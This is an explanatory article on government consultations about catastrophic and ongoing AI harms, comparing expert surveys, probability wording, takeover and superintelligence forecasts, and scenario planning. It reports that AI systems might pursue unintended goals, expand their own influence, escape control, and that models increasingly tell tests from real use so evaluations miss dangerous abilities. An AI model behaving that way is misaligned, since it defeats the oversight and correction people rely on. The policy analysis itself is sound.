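# Public consultation on catastrophic and ongoing harms from advanced AI

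## What is a public consultation on AI risk, and what do people disagree about in one?

In a public consultation, a government formally invites anyone to comment on a policy question or proposal within a set period. Britain, Australia, Canada and other countries have held consultations on artificial intelligence (AI), asking what harm the most capable systems do or might do, and what the law should require of the companies that build them. Companies, researchers, charities and private citizens send conflicting replies. Some describe fraud and unfair decisions that are already happening, while others fear millions of deaths or a loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Officials have to summarise all the replies, and ministers have to decide what to do.

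### From consultation paper to decision

Britain has a written procedure for public consultations, and consultations elsewhere follow a broadly similar order. A department first publishes a paper that explains the problem, describes what ministers are considering and asks readers questions. Under the UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018*, a short set of rules for departments, the paper should give people enough information for an informed answer and ask only necessary questions. Where possible, it should assess the costs and benefits of each option. Departments should consult while a policy is still at "a formative stage", and should not ask about anything on which they already have a final view. The rules set no minimum period, so each department has to weigh the delay caused by a long consultation against the worse answers produced by a short one.

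People then send in their submissions until the closing date, when the page on GOV.UK, the government's website, changes from "open" to "closed" and shows the message "We are analysing your feedback", according to *Consultations*, a guide for the civil servants who run these pages. Officials sort the submissions and may publish an account of them at this point. The process ends with the government response, which summarises the submissions and sets out what the government will do. Under the principles, the government should publish this within 12 weeks or explain the delay, and should state how many responses arrived and how they informed the policy. The decision usually takes effect through separate documents, such as an implementation plan, new guidelines or a bill. The principles have no legal force, though other law sometimes requires a government to consider the submissions.

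Officials therefore write both the questions and the summary of the answers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries on policy, says in its guidelines on citizen participation that governments usually define the issues, set the questions and manage the process. If officials ask only whether people are worried about AI, a respondent has no obvious place to write that a certain harm is unlikely but permanent. If someone makes that point anyway, it appears in the summary only if the official drafting the summary has a heading for it.

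### Other ways of asking

In a call for evidence (in the United States, a request for information), a government gathers facts and views before it has a proposal. This overlaps with a consultation. *Calls for evidence*, another guide for GOV.UK editors, reserves the label for cases where officials want to "ask for people's views, but not as part of a consultation", and adds that using it for an actual consultation could have legal consequences. But the current guidance on *Consultations* covers "requests for people's views on a question", which is close to the same thing. The Consultation Institute's *Calls for evidence* argues that the two have the same function, since in both a public body asks for views on something it expects to change. Its examples include the call for evidence that informed British policy on Covid vaccine passports. The practical difference for readers of AI policy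 is that a call for evidence commits the government to less.

In a parliamentary inquiry, legislators choose the questions. In the British House of Commons, a committee of up to 11 members monitors each government department. It chooses its own line of inquiry, takes written and oral evidence, and publishes a report, to which the government usually has 60 days to reply (UK Parliament, *Select Committees*). Members can also question witnesses about their claims, which doesn't happen with written submissions. A witness who says that AI could be "catastrophic" may have to explain how many deaths that means and by when.

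Opinion polls and citizens' assemblies differ from all of these in who takes part. Anyone may answer a consultation, so its respondents are self-selected. Pollsters question a random sample, which lets them estimate what the whole population thinks, but they ask short questions of people who may never have considered the matter. The OECD points out that open online surveys are not representative, though they can look like polls.

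A citizens' assembly gives randomly chosen people time to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Organisers typically send between 2,000 and 30,000 random invitations, then randomly draw members from those who accept, so that the group resembles the population in age, gender, place and social background. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that the centre, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held with the University of Geneva in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed a questionnaire, 177 were willing and able to give up four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them. The members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans.

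One form of consultation can also lead to another. In June 2026, an Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended that the government set up a citizens' assembly on AI, according to *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from Fine Gael, the party of the committee's vice-chair.

### Kinds of harm

Advanced AI, or frontier AI, means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. The UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for that year's international AI Safety Summit that did not represent government policy, defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and named the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. The systems that fit this definition change as the technology improves, so two people who answered the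 same question a year apart may have had quite different systems in mind. In 2023, AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, often got stuck in loops. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, and that figure is already out of date.

Ongoing harm is harm that AI already causes. Criminals clone a voice and persuade an executive to transfer millions, or convince a parent that a child needs money at once. People make sexual images of others without their consent. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that somebody had done this to them. Medical algorithms have misdiagnosed patients in the United States. Nobody seriously disputes that these things happen, but it is unclear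 how often, because victims are embarrassed to report them and most of the evidence comes from collections of individual incidents.

Catastrophic harm is harm on the scale of mass death or very large economic loss. For example, a group might use AI to help make and release a dangerous pathogen. An AI-assisted cyberattack might shut down a country's electricity or payments for weeks. An AI system with authority over weapons or financial markets might act in ways that its operators could not stop in time. There is no agreed threshold for "catastrophic", which makes estimates harder to compare. The British discussion paper uses the word in its main text without specifying a number of deaths or a loss in pounds.

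Existential risk is narrower. It is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Examples would include a pathogen that left no survivors, or AI systems that acted to increase their own influence and could not be dislodged. Humanity could also lose control more slowly, if governments and firms handed over one decision after another to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better, until it was no longer possible to take the decisions back. A disaster that kills millions is not existential if the survivors can rebuild and govern themselves.

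### Four separate disagreements

Arguments about these harms mix together four questions that people can answer independently. Severity is how much damage a harm would do, and to how many people, if it occurred. Probability is how likely it is within a stated period and under stated safeguards. Timing is when it could first occur, and so how long governments have to prepare. Recoverability is whether people could stop the damage and undo it, how fast, and with what resources.

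An estimate of probability needs to state the period it covers. A chance of 1 in 1,000 each year comes to about 3% over thirty years and nearly 10% over a century, so two respondents who agree about the risk can sound relaxed and alarmed because they use different periods. An estimate also needs to state which safeguards it assumes, since a low estimate that assumes strict regulation is a poor argument against regulating.

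The British discussion paper shows, in the case of loss of control, that people can agree on one of the four and disagree on another. Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility, and one that could be "permanent and catastrophic". So people who would have described its severity in much the same way disagreed about its probability, and those who thought it likely disagreed about when it would happen.

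Recoverability often depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can keep a model on its own computers and let customers send it requests, which allows it to withdraw access if something goes wrong. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the trained parameters. Anyone can then copy and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Two respondents might agree on how many criminals would misuse a model and how much each would steal, but still disagree about publishing it, because only one of them puts much value on being able to reverse the decision.

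The differences matter because they call for different policies. Two engineers might agree that a national blackout would kill thousands and that the chance of an AI-assisted one over the next decade is 1 in 100. But one thinks grid operators could restore power in three days, while the other thinks it would take months because replacement parts are scarce. The first may be content with drills and repair crews, but the second has reason to ask for limits on AI systems before any attack.

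### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that AI-assisted fraud is certain to cost a country £50 million every year, and that each year there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI disaster that would cost £100 billion. All the figures in this example are invented. A standard way to compare the two is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its chance. This is, in effect, the average yearly cost over a very long run.

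| Harm | Loss if it occurs | Chance each year | Expected loss each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | £50 million | certain | £50 million |
| Disaster, higher estimate | £100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | £100 million |
| Disaster, lower estimate | £100 billion | 1 in 10,000 | £10 million |

The disaster's expected loss is twice that of the fraud on the higher estimate of its probability and a fifth of it on the lower, although in almost every year the disaster costs nothing. The two expected losses are equal, at £50 million, when the probability is 1 in 2,000. Two respondents can therefore agree on the cost of both harms and on the arithmetic, but still recommend opposite priorities to the government because they disagree about the probability.

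Waiting does little to show which respondent is right. A country has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster if the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 99.9% chance if it is 1 in 10,000. Both respondents expected a decade without a disaster, so living through one gives neither much reason to change their mind.

Expected loss also leaves out whether anyone can repair the damage. Two disasters might each cost £100 billion in the year they strike. Engineers can rebuild the networks damaged by the first, but the second does the same harm every year because copies of the model that caused it are still in circulation. If an analyst counts only the first year, the two losses are equal. Counting the later years corrects for this. At £100 billion a year for thirty years, the second disaster costs £3 trillion, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of it each year gives an expected loss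 of £300 million a year, six times that of the fraud. But someone has to decide how much later losses should count today and how many years to include, and for extinction the losses have no final year.

The comparison also depends on timing. If no system able to cause the disaster will exist for ten years, fraud will have cost £500 million before the larger risk begins, which is a reason to deal with fraud now. The delay also gives time to prepare for the disaster, but if preparation takes eight years, it would have to start within the next two to be finished in time.

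### Optimists and sceptics

A summary that sorts respondents by their general attitude, as Canada's did in part with the words "optimism" and "skepticism", leaves out these distinctions. The labels are also ambiguous. A sceptic may doubt that AI will bring the promised benefits, that it will ever be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or both. Someone who expects AI to become immensely capable is optimistic about the technology but may be terrified of the result.

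In the Swiss survey, many respondents saw both benefits and harms in AI. When asked how they felt overall about its impact on society, 37% were positive, about 30% neutral and 31% negative, and the EPFL AI Center described opinion as "balanced between optimism and pessimism". But 63% of the same people agreed that AI makes life simpler and more practical, and nearly 69% considered it a serious threat to privacy and data security. Those shares add up to well over 100%, so at least three in ten respondents must have held both views. A reader who saw only the answers to the overall question might have assumed that these views belonged to two separate groups.

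Even the more detailed questions in that survey did not separate some of the dimensions. In one, 63% said they were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Someone who thinks this is likely but manageable could give that answer, and might want better monitoring of systems already in use. Someone who sees a 1-in-10,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe could give the same answer, but might want a ban on releasing any model that can't be withdrawn afterward.

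## How severe and how likely do the experts whom governments rely on think the harms are?

In October 2023, a week before it hosted the AI Safety Summit, the British government published three papers on frontier AI. One was the discussion paper that described the split among experts over loss of control. In the second, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, officials looked barely two years ahead and judged that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the third, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, after consulting more than 50 experts.

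In Annex A, officials wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future systems that were misaligned (pursuing goals their makers did not intend) or poorly controlled. They also reported that many experts considered this "a risk with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

A risk can be very unlikely without being ruled out. Before an AI system could threaten humanity's existence, it would have to gain some control over weapons, financial systems or something equally important, be able to manipulate them, and defeat people's attempts to stop it. If each of these three steps had a 1-in-10 chance once the earlier ones had happened (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. Many people would call that very low, even though nobody could rule out any of the steps. "Not ruled out" is a weak claim because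 it fits a chance of one in a million as well as a chance of one in three.

British officials plan for some very unlikely events. A risk generally qualifies for the government's internal National Security Risk Assessment if there is evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of it happening in the next year, according to a methodology document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. An expert could therefore think an AI disaster very unlikely and still think the government should prepare for it.

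The two statements suited different people. The Journal, an Irish news site, headlined its story *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, Rishi Sunak presented the papers as "being honest with people about the risks". But the government also promised not to "rush to regulate", a phrase that appeared in the headline of CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*. Those who thought talk of extinction a distraction could quote the low likelihood, and some of the experts in Annex A feared that such talk would draw attention away from "more immediate and certain risks". At the summit, one discussion group called the societal risks of systems already in use "an existential threat to democracy", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit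 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023).

### What "highly unlikely" means

The wording is slightly different in the executive summary of Annex A, where many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". British intelligence analysts use a Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), on which that phrase means a chance of about 10% to 20%. A "remote chance" is at most about 5%. A civil servant who applied the yardstick would conclude that many experts put the chance of an existential threat as high as one in five. The experts probably meant far less, but officials gave no percentage or time period to confirm this.

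Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement separately from the probability of the event. Confidence depends on the quality of the evidence and on how quickly the situation is changing, so an analyst can call an event unlikely and add that this judgement is based on little evidence. The two statements in Annex A, read together, amount to roughly that.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-security agency, was more precise about a nearer risk. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat* said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years, and referred readers to the yardstick for the probability that phrase represents. Because the prediction has a probability and a period, people can later check whether it came true.

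The same percentage can get opposite labels, even on a fixed scale. The National Risk Register, the public version of the internal assessment, scores likelihood from 1 to 5. Because it deals mainly with rare emergencies, the top score starts at only 25%, as the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* shows. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the label for the next band down, 5–25%, as "highly unlikely" for a cyber attack. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials call the same band "High" for a pandemic. Both labels make sense, because a 15% chance is low for events in general and high for a national emergency.

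Officials have usually kept AI out of this scoring. The 2023 register described it separately from the scored risks. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (2025) listed it among 26 chronic risks, which are long-term problems such as climate change. It said the nature of such problems makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective", and used scenarios instead. Even if officials scored AI, the register's method would leave out some of what worries people most about it. Each entry is a "reasonable worst-case scenario", and officials discard highly unlikely variations before scoring it, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*.

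### 272 experts and 24 risks

Researchers from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland have tried to supply the missing numbers through an expert elicitation, a structured survey in which experts give numerical judgements. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people in 37 countries who worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. The panel included staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers from financial firms, according to MIT's website for the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. About 79% came from Europe or North America, and 68% were men. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the researchers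 report that it had no influence on the results.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. In September 2025, participants gave ratings and could add reasons. In October and again in November, they saw charts of the group's answers and other participants' anonymous reasons, and could revise their own. This method lets people learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most eminent, and it removes disagreements that come only from misreading a definition. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

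The 24 risks came from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 documented risks into types. They include discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud, misinformation, unemployment, environmental damage and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Participants rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. "Substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something without a price, such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion in a pilot, then raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that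 every year. As a result, no level covers losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

Each expert did this for two scenarios, both running to September 2030. Under "business as usual", governments and companies continue what they already do but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, together with AI misalignment.

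| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Mitigations lowered the expected severity of every risk, but five stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. Three of the five are in the table, and the other two are environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). One participant called power centralisation "stubbornly persistent" because the companies that build AI are also well placed to collect its benefits.

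The size of the reductions is hard to interpret. The researchers described the mitigations briefly to keep participants from fixing on a particular budget, so one expert may have pictured a licensing law and another a set of voluntary tests. The highest risks also had the most room to fall. A government can't tell from these figures how much any particular measure would achieve.

The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be combined into one probability. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be 85% with independent risks or 10% with risks that always occurred together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, a biological weapon made with AI's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

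An event counts as "catastrophic" if it causes either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, though a million deaths would be far worse. A $100 billion loss is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly economic output, and a cyberattack could cause one without killing anyone. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have had different ways of reaching the threshold in mind, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to mass death.

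### A survey with a much lower threshold

In 2025, 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law assessed five threats to Australia. Good Ancestors, a charity that campaigns for stronger AI regulation, ran the survey and described it in *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to a government consultation on cybersecurity. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, published the results for a wider audience in *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025).

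Participants judged how likely each threat was to cause "moderate" or greater harm in Australia within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than A$20 million in economic cost. They then judged how severe the harm would be if it occurred, with "catastrophic" meaning more than 1,000 deaths or more than A$20 billion in economic cost. They estimated a 40–50% chance of at least moderate harm from AI that gives people access to dangerous capabilities, such as building biological weapons, and a 10–20% chance from loss of control.

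The experts thought different threats were the most likely and the most severe. About 71% thought unreliable AI agents were likely (at least a 55% chance) to cause moderate or greater harm, while 18% thought the same of loss of control. But 54% thought loss of control would be catastrophic if it happened.

The next table puts the two studies beside the British paper and a forecasting tournament that Saeri and colleagues cite for comparison.

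| Source | Harm | Threshold | Period | Assumed safeguards | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over US$100 billion or equivalent | 5 years | No new ones | 21.5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Dangerous capabilities | The same | 5 years | Pragmatic mitigations | 12% |
| Good Ancestors | Access to dangerous capabilities | Over 9 deaths or over A$20 million, in Australia | 5 years | Not specified | 40–50% |
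| Forecasting tournament | AI catastrophe | 800 million deaths | To 2030 | Not specified | 0.01–0.35% |
| UK government, 2023 | Existential threat | Not quantified | Not specified | Not specified | "Very low likelihood" |

One person could consistently give all the answers in the last column, because each study set a different death threshold. The international study's threshold is more than 100,000 times the Australian one, and the tournament's is 800 times the international study's. The chance of reaching a death threshold can only fall or stay the same as the threshold rises, so the column doesn't show that the Australian experts were about twice as worried about dangerous capabilities as the international panel, or that the forecasters were barely worried at all.

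Experts can also give similar probabilities but differ in how pessimistic they are. The international panel gave AI misalignment about a 17% chance of catastrophe, and the Australians gave loss of control a 10–20% chance of moderate harm. The two categories overlap but aren't identical. If they were the same, the international panel would be much more pessimistic, because it gave about the same probability to a vastly larger disaster.

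The words used for likelihood and severity also make these judgments harder to compare. The Strategist's contributors described a 10–20% chance of losing control as "far from a remote chance". That is correct on the British yardstick, where a remote chance is at most about 5%. But on the same yardstick, 10–20% is "highly unlikely", the phrase officials used in 2023 to reassure readers about existential risk. Severity labels vary too. A cyber attack that kills 150 people would count as "moderate" in the British register but "significant" in the Australian survey, even though the survey's method came from Britain.

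Comparisons with everyday risks need the same details. According to a commentary published by the University of Queensland (2026), the risk of death on a commercial flight is 1 in 30 million, and AI experts put the risk from AI 30,000 times higher, which works out to 1 in 1,000. But AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight, so readers also need to know whether that figure is per year, per century or per person.

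### Reasons to doubt the numbers

People who worry about AI are more likely to study its risks, and more likely to answer a survey about them. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited through channels they could track, 163 completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. Participants rated the risks in their own specialisms, where their concern may be greatest. The Government Office for Science had warned in 2023 about selection bias in expert surveys, and had pointed out that many of the people who predicted the imminent arrival of human-level AI had a commercial interest in it. Random polls of the public have less selection bias, but they reach few specialists.

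Saeri and colleagues reply that only specialists can tell 24 technical risks apart. Their data also allow a partial check, because all participants, whatever their field, chose the three risks that concerned them most. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%) and power centralisation (24%). Both were also among the five risks rated most severe, so specialists' worries about their own subjects do not fully explain the severity ranking. The two rankings were far from identical, though, with overreliance on AI eighth by concern and only 20th by severity.

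Selection bias is a good reason to distrust the panel's exact percentages, but it would have to be very large to make the risk negligible. If the panel had overstated the risk from dangerous capabilities tenfold, the true figure would be about 2%, which would still score 3 out of 5 for likelihood on the British register.

A harder problem is that none of the experts has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, because none on this scale has happened. Forecasters with a proven record on other subjects tend to give lower probabilities for extreme outcomes than specialists do. The researchers respond that their averages are broadly within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is a loose test, since 20% and 2% are a factor of ten apart. But forecasters earn their reputations on questions that are settled fairly soon, and success with those doesn't show that they can judge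 something unprecedented.

Events up to September 2030 will test these estimates better than they could test an estimate of a 1-in-1,000 risk. If 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then, and the other six at least a 5% chance, then on average at least two should do so, whether or not the risks are correlated. One disaster could count under several risks. If there were no catastrophes, that would not prove the panel wrong, because strongly correlated risks often produce either several or none, but its later estimates would deserve less trust.

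Averages also hide disagreement. Suppose that two experts in a group of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 90% and the other eight put it at 4%. The average is about 21%, though nobody in the group gave an estimate near that. The published range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, measures uncertainty about the average rather than how far apart the experts were, so it does not show whether they were split like this. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical precedent. The Australian medians hide a similar spread. The median answer for loss of control was 10–20%, but nearly a fifth of the experts put it at 55% or more.

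If a government has no reason to trust one expert more than another, the mean is still a sensible number to use in a calculation of expected loss. But it is a poor guide to what the experts would advise. In the invented group of ten, the two pessimists might want to halt development, the other eight might want only monitoring, and a policy designed for a 21% risk might satisfy none of them. The researchers have published their data, so officials can examine the individual answers before they rely on the mean.

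A government could not decide what to do from an agreed probability alone. Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would probably require action. That argument depends on an agreed limit on acceptable risk, which a House of Commons committee found that Britain's approach to AI does not define. It also depends on evidence about which measures work and what they cost, neither of which the study covered. The British register already gives a catastrophic pandemic a 5–25% chance, and the government responds by planning for one. With AI, ministers could also place limits on the companies that build the systems, so they would have more options to weigh at the same probability.

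## How soon could the harms come, and could they be undone?

How much time ministers have determines which of those options they can still use. In November 2026, the AI researcher Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano used to run AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that by a takeover he meant AI systems would "call the shots" and nobody could stop them, not even the US president. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible.

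Later that month, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimated that full automation was as likely to come before 2040 as after it. He gave this estimate in a podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because they concern different events. People might automate all work and keep control of the machines, or AI systems might take over before they could do every job. The table adds other forecasts from the same month, including those Christiano gave on Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026) and one by Patel (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel 2026). "Superintelligence" here means AI much better than people at almost everything. An "intelligence explosion" is a period of very fast progress in which AI systems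 do the research that improves AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | Nearer 10% than 1% within a year; about 50% within three years at full speed |
| Christiano | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if developers do not slow down |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
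| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

Christiano's two takeover figures differ because the lower one, 10% a year, allows for the possibility that developers slow down. That rate comes to only 27% over three years. He thought the risk at full speed was "significantly more" than 10% a year, and about 21% a year would be enough to bring the three-year risk to 50%.

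Erdil and Kokotajlo did forecast the same event, and Patel's debate shows why they disagree. If AI systems take over AI research, they could find ways to get more out of the same chips and data. The improved systems would then do the research better, and if this loop ran long enough, it might compress ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies will probably automate their research fully in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that the loop would run that far.

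Forecasters who specialise in AI and skilled general forecasters had already disagreed on a similar question. In a pilot study that Bengio and colleagues cite, the specialists gave a median 20% chance that, within the next few years, six years of AI progress would happen in two, while the general forecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, with little consensus on which was most likely.

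Expert views have also been changing quickly. Patel wrote that earlier in 2026 superintelligence had seemed "at least the better part of a decade" away, and that this changed over three months, partly because an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, found that AI was already speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The British government allows itself about three months to respond to a consultation, so a forecast in a submission may be out of date by the time officials summarise it.

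Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects more gradual change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he treats AI as a "normal technology" unless something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern, and argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, which gives his view some support. Bengio and colleagues note that after medical AI matches doctors in research settings, it often needs another three to five years for approval, training and installation. But slow adoption delays only the harms that depend on it. Someone could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, before other organisations start using it.

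### What people ask for when they expect harm soon

An ordinary law is of little use to a respondent who expects an AI takeover within three years. If a bill takes two years to pass and a new regulator needs another year to hire staff (both figures are invented), the rules would take effect just as the three years ran out. That respondent is more likely to ask for emergency powers, such as the authority to shut down a data centre, or for companies to stop voluntarily.

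Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's view that developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", until they can protect their work from theft. He thought fixing security would take months, possibly six to 12. He reasoned that a company might later want to slow down because its models had become dangerous, but a rival who had stolen the models could race ahead anyway. He admitted that few people share his view.

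People who expect slower change can ask the government to watch for danger and act when it appears, but this works only if the danger is visible in time. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, another participant told Narayanan that his position assumed there would be a clear warning sign before it was too late, and he agreed. A respondent who opposes strict rules because they expect a warning is therefore relying on monitoring, and the government needs people with the access and skill to notice the warning.

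For a government deciding when to start preparing for catastrophe, the chance that advanced AI arrives early matters more than the median forecast, so a median of 2040 is not a reason to wait. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but also gives a one-in-five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and agreed with Kokotajlo that society needs a serious plan. Someone who expects progress to stall may see no need to prepare yet, and may prefer to spend the money on tackling fraud or retraining workers.

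It also helps to ask respondents separately where AI is heading and how fast. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) points out that predictions of imminent superintelligence combine a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. A respondent can accept that AI will eventually automate AI research and still doubt that it will do so within a few years. A question about whether "superintelligence is coming" would not reveal that doubt.

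### Planning without agreeing on a date

Canadian officials have tried discussing scenarios, which doesn't require anyone to settle when the harms could come. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios that the group discussed and its suggestions.

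The organisers combined five possible rates of progress with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They chose five of the 30 combinations as scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026, and more reliable | Misuse by criminals and terrorists | Promote adoption, strengthen cyber defences |
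| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks but not all | Failures in critical systems; people gradually lose their role in decisions | Manage disruption, coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more superintelligences that people can control | War between their owners | International cooperation to prevent conflict |
| Hyperpower | One superintelligence that people can control | Global tyranny | International cooperation so that it serves everyone |
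| Rogue ASI | One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | Human extinction or permanent loss of power | International cooperation to prevent anyone from building one |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that the organisers could have chosen 2027 or 2035 as the year instead, which would only have changed how likely each level of capability was. Officials can therefore discuss what they would do about a rogue superintelligence without first agreeing on whether or when one will exist.

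They can then sort policies by how many scenarios each would help in. "No regrets" policies, such as reporting AI incidents, protecting whistleblowers and detecting new pathogens, are useful in most or all of them. "Necessary bets" matter mainly in one scenario. For example, a treaty to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence would have little purpose if progress stalled. Officials who expect a stall and those who expect superintelligence by 2028 can both support the "no regrets" policies.

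The method helps less with the second list, because whether a bet is worth making depends on how likely its scenario is. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments should begin both lists as soon as possible, since there may be no time to do so after a sudden advance. They think even a 5% chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible to have no plan. They also call the cost of acting now "relatively modest", but do not estimate it. Archives that would survive an internet shutdown might be cheap, while a worldwide limit on how far businesses may automate could cost a great deal.

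The number of scenarios involving an outcome is also no guide to how likely that outcome is. Three of the five involve superintelligence, but the organisers deliberately favoured extreme cases because governments had neglected them. In two scenarios, people control a superintelligence. The organisers thought such control highly unlikely on short timelines, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

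Scenarios are better for finding out whether a plan works. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called this "scenario scrutiny" and said that many ambitious plans for AI turn out not to work when people go through them in detail. The Ottawa group similarly tested the idea that a pause in technical progress would bring safety. In the AI Stall discussion, one participant concluded that wider adoption alone would "entirely change the national security landscape".

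### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the problem of choosing when to act the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects. If governments act too early, they may impose rules that are needless, ineffective or even harmful, and hard to remove. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected when the harm arrives.

Acting early can go wrong. Suppose a government had decided to regulate only models that took a very large amount of computing power to train. Developers have since made models more capable by refining them after initial training and by letting them compute for longer before they answer. The rule would therefore miss some of the systems it was meant to catch, while a company with a large but harmless model would still have to comply.

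A less obvious problem with waiting is that good evidence may never come. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for proof, because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

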